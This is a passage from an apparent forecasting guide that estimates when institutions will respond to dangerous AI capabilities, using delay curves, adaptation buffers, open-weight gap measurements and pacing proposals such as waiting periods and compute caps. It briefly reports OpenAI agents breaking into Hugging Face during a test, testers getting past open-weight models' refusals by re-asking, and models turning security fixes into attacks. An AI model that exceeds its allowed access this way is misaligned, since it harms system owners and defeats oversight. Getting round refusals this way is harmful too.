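*C* is the date when the capability arrives, *G* is the time from then until an event makes it public, and *T* is the delay from that event to the response. *G* is zero if a company announces the capability on the day it arrives, and has no upper limit because some capabilities never cause a public event. The forecaster needs a probability distribution for each of the three.

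### The sum

The ten invented cases from the survival table supply a delay curve. An estimated 20% of events brought a response within six months, and 43% within twelve. Suppose the capability will arrive 6, 12 or 24 months from now, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and will cause a public event immediately. The chance of a response by month 18 is then:

| Capability arrives | Probability | Time left for a response | Chance of a response in that time | Product |
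|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 0.3 | 12 months | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Month 12 | 0.4 | 6 months | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Month 24 | 0.3 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.21 |

For any deadline *d*, the formula is:

P(*R* ≤ *d*) = Σ P(*C* = *c*) × *F*(*d* − *c*)

The sum runs over all possible capability dates, and *F* is zero when no time is left. A forecaster who assumed an instant response would give 70%, the chance that the capability arrives by month 18. The difference of 49 percentage points is the chance that the capability exists at month 18 and nobody has responded. That may be the most useful of the three figures for someone running a hospital network.

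| Deadline | Chance of a response | Chance if responses were instant | Chance of a capability without a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 6% | 70% | 64% |
| Month 18 | 21% | 70% | 49% |
| Month 24 | 34% | 100% | 66% |
| Month 30 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If the event may come later than the capability, the forecaster also sums over the possible gaps between them:

P(*R* ≤ *d*) = Σ Σ P(*C* = *c*) × P(*G* = *g* given *c*) × *F*(*d* − *c* − *g*)

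If the event is equally likely to come immediately or six months after the capability, the chance of a response by month 18 falls from 21% to 13%. A company that keeps a dangerous capability secret for six months can therefore delay the public response considerably, even if officials act as fast as usual once they learn of it.

The 21% estimate is rough because the delay curve comes from only ten cases. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 5% to 59% for a response within six months, and from 19% to 78% for one within twelve. Using both low ends in the sum gives 8%, and using both high ends gives 47%. Even 47% is well below the 70% we get by assuming an instant response.

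### Choosing the capability dates

Forecasters can take capability dates from a published forecast, but should adjust them for how accurate its source has been. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, greatly underestimated AI progress, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd found that reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

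This correction also affects the response date. Suppose a chief executive says a capability is six months away. If it does arrive in month 6, the same delay curve gives a 57% chance of a response by month 24. If it is equally likely to arrive in month 6, 12 or 18, the chance is 40%.

### A short simulation

The sum becomes awkward when there are many possible dates or when the parts affect one another. It's then easier to simulate the process many times in a spreadsheet or a short program:

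1. Draw a capability date. In the example, this is month 6 in 30% of runs, month 12 in 40% and month 24 in 30%.
2. Draw the time until a public event, allowing for runs in which no event occurs. In the example, it is always zero.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 to choose the delay. Below 0.10 the delay is 2 months, from there to 0.20 it is 3, to 0.31 it is 8, to 0.43 it is 11, to 0.57 it is 17 and to 0.71 it is 22. Above 0.71, no response comes within two years.
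4. Add the three parts and note whether the response came by the deadline.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and divide the number of runs with a response in time by 10,000.

Runs without an event or a response stay in the total, for the same reason that censored cases stay in the data. With 10,000 runs, random variation will usually move the answer by less than one percentage point. More runs would reduce this variation, but not the much larger uncertainty from having only ten cases.

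Each instrument needs its own simulation. For an agency rule under a new law, step 3 has one draw for the statute and one for the rule, and a run counts only if both arrive.

### The adaptation buffer

For a dangerous capability, the date when almost anyone can use it is a more meaningful deadline than a fixed one such as month 18, which is often arbitrary. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before that date, when only a few leading models have the capability, an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use this period to prepare because they know what criminals will soon be able to do.

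The buffer is limited because copying an ability is much cheaper than creating it. Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the most advanced models and those aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can watch the few computing clusters able to train the best model of the day. But the cost of reaching last year's level keeps falling, and Toner writes that a task often moves from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip in only a couple of years. Toner compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

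Toner therefore argues that permanent restrictions on access would be intrusive and ineffective. She prefers to use the buffer for defence, for example by helping infrastructure operators improve their security or planning for recovery from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argued for adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems themselves.

The buffer and the response delay can be compared directly if they start on the same day. If the buffer lasts *B* months and the event becomes public *G* months into it, the chance of a response before the ability is widely available is *F*(*B* − *G*). For example, a six-month buffer with two months of secrecy leaves four months for the public response.

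### How long is the buffer now?

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the buffer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap by looking up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

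The gap appears to be wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the second result, which rests on fewer tests.

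These gaps are shorter than most of the delays in the example:

| Buffer | Events with a response in time |
|---|---|
| 3 months (all abilities) | 20% |
| 6 to 7 months (cybersecurity) | 20% |
| 12 months | 43% |

The first two rows are equal because no response in the ten cases came between months 3 and 8. With more cases, a seven-month buffer would show a somewhat higher chance of a response in time than a three-month one. If the buffer is equally likely to last 3, 7 or 12 months, the chance of a response in time is the average of the three figures, 28%.

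The twelve-month row may better estimate how long it takes before people can run a capability at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best models within a year. The largest open-weight models need far more expensive equipment, which an organised criminal group could rent but a casual hacker might not bother to.

The actual response to Claude Mythos Preview fits this pattern. The executive order was issued well before even the shortest buffer ended, but it did not fix any software. If the October estimate is right, the buffer was nearly over by early November. By then, open-source maintainers had still not patched most of the flaws reported to them, though many of the reports were recent. The comparison should use the defence that people need, which here is an installed patch.

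### What the gap estimates leave out

The estimates measure when models reach the same test score, which is only a proxy for when criminals can do the same damage. The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months on those with private questions, compared with four to six months on those with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. If the cybersecurity gap were twice as long as measured, the share of events with a response in time would rise from 20% to 43%.

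Raschka's figure also changes between releases. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Using 64 days in the example would halve the chance of a response in time, from 20% to 10%. Averages over several months are steadier, and Epoch AI found an average overall gap of four months from January to late May 2026. No open-weight model has yet matched the abilities of the newest closed models, so those gaps are censored cases that neither figure covers. AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will catch up with Mythos Preview.

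The start of the buffer is also uncertain because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That extra time helps only defenders who know about the ability or have access to it, such as Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing.

Safeguards are another omission. A closed model may have an ability but refuse to use it for an attack, and its developer can monitor and ban users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers usually got past the refusals by asking again. An open-weight model is therefore easier to misuse than a closed model with the same score. However, a theft or a jailbreak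 can end the buffer before any open-weight model catches up.

Price affects how many people can use a capability. AISI estimates that a long run on the simulated network cost $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro was also less capable. At the lower prices, an attacker can afford many more attempts.

Finally, a defensive measure can help attackers if people are slow to adopt it. In October Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. A fix released inside the buffer protects people only after they install it, and for a short time it may show attackers where to look.

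### Lengthening the buffer

Toner proposes two ways to gain time. One is to delay wide access for a while, as companies do when they keep a new model private. The other is to forecast specific dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation can start before the first model has them.

An early forecast could be as useful as a long restriction. If defenders start six months before the capability arrives and the open-weight gap is another six, they have twelve months, and the chance of a response in time rises from 20% to 43%. But this assumes that institutions respond to a forecast as much as they do to an event. The biologists' warning about recombinant DNA, which led to no statute, gives little reason to expect that. Companies and security teams are more likely than legislatures to act on a forecast.

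The buffer can also turn out shorter than expected. Toner points out that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Several new threats could arrive at once, along with economic or political upheaval. Toner argues that preparing during the buffer is the best available strategy against misuse, but doesn't argue that the buffer will be long enough.

### Do faster progress and faster responses go together?

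The calculations so far use the same delay curve whether the capability arrives in month 6 or month 24. This keeps them simple but is probably wrong. Faster AI progress may cause larger and more visible events, which bring quicker reactions. But it may also slow reactions by leaving officials less time to draft remedies and hire experts, or by confronting them with several events at once.

To allow for this, the forecaster replaces *F*(*t*) with a separate curve for each capability date. Suppose only the earliest date is affected:

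| If the capability arrives in month 6 | Chance of a response within 12 months of it | Overall chance by month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Delays are half as long | 71% | 29% |
| Delays do not change | 43% | 21% |
| Delays are twice as long | 20% | 14% |

If the delays are halved, as many responses arrive in twelve months as would normally arrive in twenty-four, so the figure comes from *F*(24). If they are doubled, it comes from *F*(6). Either change affects the overall chance less than the chance given early arrival, because the capability has only a 30% chance of arriving that early.

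The range of response dates is wider if an early capability brings a quick response and a late one a slow response, and narrower if an early capability meets a slow response. Treating the capability date and the delay as independent would underestimate the chance of a very early response in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

Fast progress could shorten the buffer as well. Suppose it cuts a twelve-month buffer to six. With unchanged delays, the chance of a response in time falls from 43% to 20%. If it also halves the delays, the chance returns to 43%, because the time available and the time needed have shrunk by the same proportion. The chance therefore falls unless institutional responses speed up at least as much as the spread of the technology.

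The older cases partly support both patterns, because the quick statutes usually followed visible harm, but a draft was usually ready too. A forecaster should calculate both versions and publish the range, here 14% to 29%. In a simulation, this means drawing the speed of AI progress first, then using it to set the capability date, the size of the event and the delay.

### Stretching a whole scenario

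Forecasters often adjust a scenario by multiplying its pace by a single factor. AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* suggested that everything might take about twice as long as in the scenario, after some early test results were behind it.

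This is a reasonable first correction for a set of closely connected capabilities, but applying it to responses makes officials slower whenever AI progress is slower. If the scenario places a committee one month after a capability, the correction moves it to about six weeks after at 65% of the pace, even though nothing about the committee's work has changed. In the ten-case example, stretching only the capability dates reduces the chance of a response by month 18 from 21% to 9%, and stretching the delays as well reduces it to 6%.

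AI Futures Project used more than one factor even to forecast capabilities. It expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and it treated AI's own contribution to research separately. A forecast of when institutions will respond should also use more than one factor.

### Conditional probabilities

*AGI Policy Readiness by 2027*, a policy brief by Josephine Schwab (2025), also adds institutional responses to *AI 2027*. It describes three kinds of future: governments respond rapidly after a crisis, they remain slow and fragmented, or some regions choose caution while others compete. It then uses conditional probabilities to estimate how likely policy is to keep pace with AI.

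This approach fits easily into the sum if each future has its own delay curve. As an invented example, suppose the three futures have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the chances of a response by month 18 are 50%, 10% and 25% respectively. The overall chance of a response by then is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 24%.

The method requires forecasters to state which political future they are assuming, whereas a single delay curve leaves that assumption unstated. The futures must not overlap, but regional divergence could easily occur alongside either a rapid or a slow American response, so it is simpler to define the futures for one jurisdiction at a time. "Keeping pace" also has no date, so forecasters need to replace it with a named instrument and a deadline before anyone can grade the forecast.

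### RAND's separate triggers

RAND's review of forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three dates that people often confuse: when a capability first exists, when it is in widely used products, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. Two forecasts that seem to conflict may concern different dates.

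Each stage can also trigger a different response. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should respond to a demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before it goes on sale. Policies on jobs and training can follow observed economic effects, though governments have to build the means to deliver them before those effects appear. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline.

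A later trigger has the same effect on the forecast as a longer delay. In the example, the chance of a response by month 18 is 21% if officials react immediately to a capability, but 6% if they wait for social effects that take another six months to appear. A cybersecurity order and a retraining programme can have different triggers, so a single AI timeline cannot be used to forecast both.

The review advises caution about using such triggers automatically. AI systems have already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, including professional examinations, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. This fits the record, in which many events brought no response, and supports treating a trigger as the start of a delay curve, with a chance that nothing follows.

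Past technologies give forecasters little basis for estimating the time between the stages. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across their sectors, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody has a validated model linking technical capability to social change. Until one exists, forecasters need wide ranges for those intervals. The review also recommends forecasts that depend on a decision, such as the chance of a response with and without a new reporting law, because an official learns little about what to do from a single figure such as 20%.

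### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is a standard way to grade a probability. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The two forecasts for month 18 would score as follows:

| Forecast | Score if a response comes | Score if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| 21%, with the delay | 0.62 | 0.04 |
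| 70%, with an instant response | 0.09 | 0.49 |

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not a response comes. If one does come by month 18, the 70% forecast will score much better, but one good score wouldn't show that its method was sound. If the true chance were 21%, the first forecast would average 0.17 over many similar questions and the 70% forecast would average 0.41. The 70% forecast would do better on average only if the true chance were above about 45%.

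The total score can also reward a forecaster for the wrong reason. If the capability does not arrive by month 18, the 21% forecast scores well, although nobody has learned anything about the delay. The forecaster should therefore ask separately whether the capability will arrive by month 12, whether a public event will follow within three months, and whether a response will follow that event within six months. Each later question is void if its condition never occurs.

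Such short-term questions also give forecasters a track record. Sarma and colleagues point out that no one can yet grade forecasts of artificial general intelligence itself, and recommend tournaments on milestones six to twenty-four months away. Skill on short-term questions may not carry over to longer-term ones, but a short-term record is better evidence than none. Several questions about the same session of Congress should count as little more than one test, because the same majority will decide most of them.

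### Updating the two calendars

New evidence about capabilities should change the capability dates first. In three months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons, including better data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, results from new models and a faster estimated trend. None of these is evidence about how quickly governments act, so they don't directly justify shortening the response delay.

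Earlier capability dates can make a response by a fixed deadline more likely and still leave people more exposed. If the probabilities of the capability arriving in months 6, 12 and 24 change to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the chance of a response by month 18 rises from 21% to 29%. The chance of having the capability without a response at month 18 also rises, from 49% to 61%, so publishing only the first figure would make the change look like an improvement.

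The passage of time is also evidence, even when nothing happens:

| What the forecaster knows | Chance of a response by month 18 |
|---|---|
| At the start | 21% |
| Month 7, and the capability has not arrived | 11% |
| Month 7, and it arrived in month 6 with no response yet | 43% |
| Month 14, and it arrived in month 6 with no response yet | 17% |

The second row removes the month 6 possibility and rescales the other two. The last row counts only the cases still waiting after eight months.

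Forecasters should update the delay curve when there is new evidence about delays, such as a completed response, a newly found case or a bill that gains a majority. Regular reviews also make sense, because people otherwise tend to revisit a forecast only after dramatic news. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) intended to update their capability forecasts regularly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their August dates had moved only slightly, although they had added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Forecasters should record the date and reason for every change, however small, and score both the old and new forecasts.

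## Allowing for responses that change the capability date

Adding a response delay to a capability date works only if the response doesn't change the pace of AI development, and some responses slow it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. The date of OpenAI's next model therefore depended partly on the response to an earlier model.

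### Simulating the feedback

The simulation described earlier can handle this if it draws a capability, an event and a response in that order, then changes the pace of development from the date of the response. It uses the new pace to calculate when the next capability arrives, draws an event and a response for that capability, and so on.

Suppose AI can already help a novice break into a hospital network and, at the present pace, will be able to break in unaided in 12 months. The assisted attacks cause a public event today. The response delay comes from the ten invented cases used earlier, and the response halves the pace of development. If the response comes in month 2, the remaining ten months of progress take twenty months, so unaided hacking arrives in month 22.

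| Response comes in | Probability | Unaided hacking arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | 10% | Month 22 |
| Month 3 | 10% | Month 21 |
| Month 8 | 11% | Month 16 |
| Month 11 | 11% | Month 13 |
| A later month, or never | 57% | Month 12 |

The average arrival date moves from month 12 to about month 14.5, but the median stays at month 12 because most responses come too late to affect it. A planner who looked only at the median would miss the one case in five in which hospitals gain nine or ten months.

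The extra time helps only a little. Suppose hospitals are also improving their defences, with a separate delay that follows the same curve. Their chance of finishing by the time unaided hacking arrives is 43% without the slowdown and 47% with it.

Halving the pace is a strong assumption. Most of the responses to the 2026 events would not change the pace, because patches, voluntary tests and a clearinghouse for software flaws don't stop anyone from training a model. Even the export directive on Fable 5 took a product off the market but did not forbid the next one. A sensible default is to assume that responses have no effect on the capability path, and to estimate separately the effect of the few that restrict training or research.

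### How timeline forecasters have handled it

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own version of the *AI 2027* timeline models in April 2025. Its median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, later than the scenario's writers expected. It attributed the difference to research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* gives no separate figure for government intervention, so readers can't tell how many of the extra years came from it or grade that part of the forecast.

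A year later FutureSearch moved its median to 2031. The update still treated the friction as real, but questioned whether it would "really slow down development that much". The evidence was mixed. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. A judge blocked the designation. The dispute had no obvious effect on Anthropic's progress. The company announced Mythos Preview about two months after Hegseth's decision, although much of the work on that model was probably done before he made it.

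The same dispute shows that government intervention can push companies toward less caution. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in 2025 and later threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company remove safeguards. The simulation should therefore allow for government actions that speed up development.

None of the three stages in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a government response. The model calculates progress from computing power, human labour, the automation of coding and "research taste", which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Growth in computing power and staff can slow because of shortages of chips, money, recruits or energy. The model estimates when AI will fully automate coding by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Eli Lifland then moved his own median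 from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

In 2026 the group began using later versions of the model to model the effects of policies. Each run assumes a policy and its start date, so the result is a forecast of what would happen if a government or company adopted that policy. The group's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was also conditional, since it made an exception for a deliberate and substantial slowdown.

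A planner can weight such forecasts by the chance of each condition, as with the three political futures earlier. If a capability has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 30% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 20%, the overall chance is 54%. Recording all three inputs also makes grading fairer. If a forecast alarms people into slowing development and the capability misses its date, a grader who saw only the 54% might wrongly blame the technical forecast.

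### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety-related projects.

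Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so there is no date from which to measure a response delay. A simulation in which every response follows a public event would never produce a delay like this one. Forecasters can add a small chance that a company slows down on its own initiative.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A forecaster who added six weeks to every later capability date would overstate the modelled effect by a factor of 14 to 21.

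The effect is so small because the calculation assumes that research and development continue. During the six weeks, staff can still run experiments, improve training methods and prepare data, with help from existing models. The run that starts in January can use all of this work, so it makes up much of the lost time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang".

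Competition could reduce the effect further. If another company is the first to reach a dangerous capability, a delay at Anthropic may not change the date at all. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because a six-week delay can remove much of one company's lead while hardly changing when the world gets the capability.

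The estimate of two or three days also doesn't measure how much the delay improves safety. The delay's stated purpose was better security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those may improve safety far more than a few days' postponement does. The estimate covers only the postponed training run, so moving 100 people away from frontier research could have an additional effect.

### What would slow capabilities more?

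A restriction has a larger effect if it slows research as well as training, applies to every new model and covers all the leading companies. Amodei's proposed waiting period meets these conditions better than postponing a single training run would. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, one after another, without human understanding. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

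The modelled effects differ widely:

| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | In use throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | From January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |
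| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | From January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

A recurring wait can delay progress by more than its own length because each generation of AI helps to build the next, and the delays accumulate if that help comes late every time. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits would not add that much time.

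These results broadly agree, but Gould and Bostock used AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, trusts its estimate of when AI will automate coding more than its estimate of how fast progress will be afterwards. The estimates are best used to rank the measures. Considerable errors in the model would not erase the difference between a few days and a year, but they could erase the difference between two months and three.

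*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the cap on computing power. Companies would log what their chips are doing, publish the share used for capabilities research and let an independent auditor check it. They would then shift most of that computing power to serving customers and to safety work. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that share by about three-quarters. Larsen and Dean call the one-year figure a rough estimate and doubt that a year would be enough to prevent a disaster.

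Verification matters because each company fears that its rivals will keep going. In June, Anthropic said that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Speaking to Fortune (2026), the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler similarly called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc slowdowns.

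Under some proposals, policy would largely determine the capability date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland argues that a slowdown of many years would need an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. A forecaster doesn't have to settle this dispute, but should give a multi-year slowdown its own probability and date instead of adding a small delay to every run.

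### Friction already in the trend

Forecasters can easily count the same friction twice. Past capability trends already reflect the effects of export controls, safety tests, hiring problems and whatever caution companies showed at the time. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend and then slows it to allow for regulation should count only friction beyond the past level.

Suppose past friction slowed progress by 10% and the forecaster expects future friction to slow it by 15%. Progress will then run at 0.85 ÷ 0.90, or about 94%, of the past trend. A capability that the trend places 24 months away will take a little over 25 months. Taking the full 15% off the trend would give more than 28 months.

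The correct adjustment also depends on what the forecast already includes. FutureSearch's 2031 date allows for government intervention, so adjusting for it again would count it twice. AI Futures Project's November dates exclude a deliberate slowdown, so a planner who expects one needs to add it. When forecasters adjust a date for "unknown factors", it helps to ask them whether those factors include politics.

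Rules on the use of AI belong in a forecast of adoption, separate from the forecast of capabilities. Some researchers argue that regulation, such as the FDA's supervision of medical devices, already strongly limits how fast AI can spread in high-stakes work. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, citing an untested update that a very influential website had just released. Whichever side is right, a rule on medical devices mainly delays the use of AI in hospitals and does much less to delay the training of a stronger model.

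### When does preparation have to start?

Institutions can avoid part of the response delay by doing the slow work before an event. The rule for timing is:

latest start = early capability estimate − preparation time

The estimate of the capability date should be an early one, because the capability has an even chance of arriving before the median date. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032. Those dates imply the following for three kinds of preparation. The first two preparation times are invented, and the third is the middle of the range estimated earlier.

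| Preparation | Time needed | Latest start for the 10% date | Latest start for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contact point for incident reports | 3 months | Spring 2027 | Spring 2032 |
| Audits of companies' computing power | 1 year | Mid-2026 | Mid-2031 |
| An agency rule under a new statute | 5 years | Mid-2022 | Mid-2027 |

To have the statute ready by the 10% date, work on it should have begun before ChatGPT's release, whereas planning for the median date could have allowed work to start as late as 2027. Forecasts have also moved since then, and Kokotajlo's median for the more advanced superhuman AI researcher is now May 2027. Where the latest workable start date has already passed, the remaining choices are to use a quicker measure, such as an order under an existing power, or to delay the capability.

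The same arithmetic applies to thresholds. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, scores rise by two points a month, and safeguards take six months to build. A threshold of 80 would give no notice, so work on the safeguards should start at 68 points. If progress speeds up to three points a month, a threshold of 68 gives only four months' notice, and the threshold should drop to 62.

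### Powers, reports and waits

Officials can act within days when they already have the power, so granting powers in advance may save more time than drafting any single order. Amodei proposes letting the government block a model's release, or its training and internal use, through a defined process that limits secret and arbitrary decisions. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies also asked the US government to help develop tools for controlling the pace of AI, because society may need "the option to buy time".

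In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four rules that such powers could support:

| Rule | How it works | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They may stockpile training data, and efficiency still improves |
| Minimum shares | For example, 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes before the most dangerous stage |
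| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Outside assessors keep each company below, say, a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe | A hostile government could use it against a company it dislikes |

The group thinks the US government could impose some kind of pacing now with little set-up time, but that preparation would make it less burdensome and more effective. The risk limit needs the most preparation because it requires competent assessors. Larsen and Dean also argue for preparing their audits early, because legislators can write a workable rule faster if companies have already built and tested the reporting system.

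Deadlines for incident reports don't help until staff have noticed a problem. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They could shorten the delay before a problem is noticed, since they might spot an incident before the company decides to report it.

A wait between models can serve the same purpose. In annawang's version, the developer files a digital fingerprint of a new model with an auditor, and staff may use the model only for safety tests for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version from the wait early, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage. Training can continue during the wait, partly because stopping it would create an overhang. If the developer releases the model to the public during the wait, outsiders can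 also learn what it can do before it speeds up the developer's own research.

### False alarms and badly aimed rules

An institution that prepares for the 10% date, by which the capability has a 10% chance of arriving, will be early nine times out of ten. The capability may still come later, so the preparation is wasted only if it becomes obsolete first. How early to start depends on what the preparation costs. If a hospital network can prevent a $20 million loss by spending $1 million on preparation, the spending is worthwhile once the chance of needing it exceeds 5%. If the preparation costs $10 million, the chance has to exceed 50%.

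Contact points, audits and draft orders have few downsides, so weak evidence is enough to justify them. Slowing development has much greater downsides, partly because it can delay medical cures. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for a slower pace, but also notes that Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Broad restrictions therefore need stronger evidence, and an expiry date or regular review limits the damage if the alarm was false.

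A rule written early can also fail to work as intended, as can happen with thresholds based on training compute. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that a higher threshold of 10²⁶ would cover about ten notable models by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators who had planned to examine ten models closely would then have about twenty times as many to examine.

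SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model in that research. From July 2027, it would also let the state's Office of Emergency Services limit progress in other ways. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but warn that it exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. A new model below that threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that companies would have to use during a wait of several months, so the exemption could defeat the waiting requirement.

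The cap and the wait would start on 1 April 2027, less than four months after the bill's introduction. Lifland and colleagues call this very fast for legislation but still fear it is too late, given their forecasts for 2027. Independent checks of the companies' reports would not become mandatory until October 2028.

Taking longer to draft the rule might fix the exemption, but the rule might then come too late for the capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues for working out the mechanisms now, because policymakers will otherwise turn to a flawed version later. Definitions, audits and enforcement are better worked out early, since they take time to develop and restrict nobody while in draft. The size of a cap or the length of a wait can stay adjustable until there is better evidence about how fast AI is improving.
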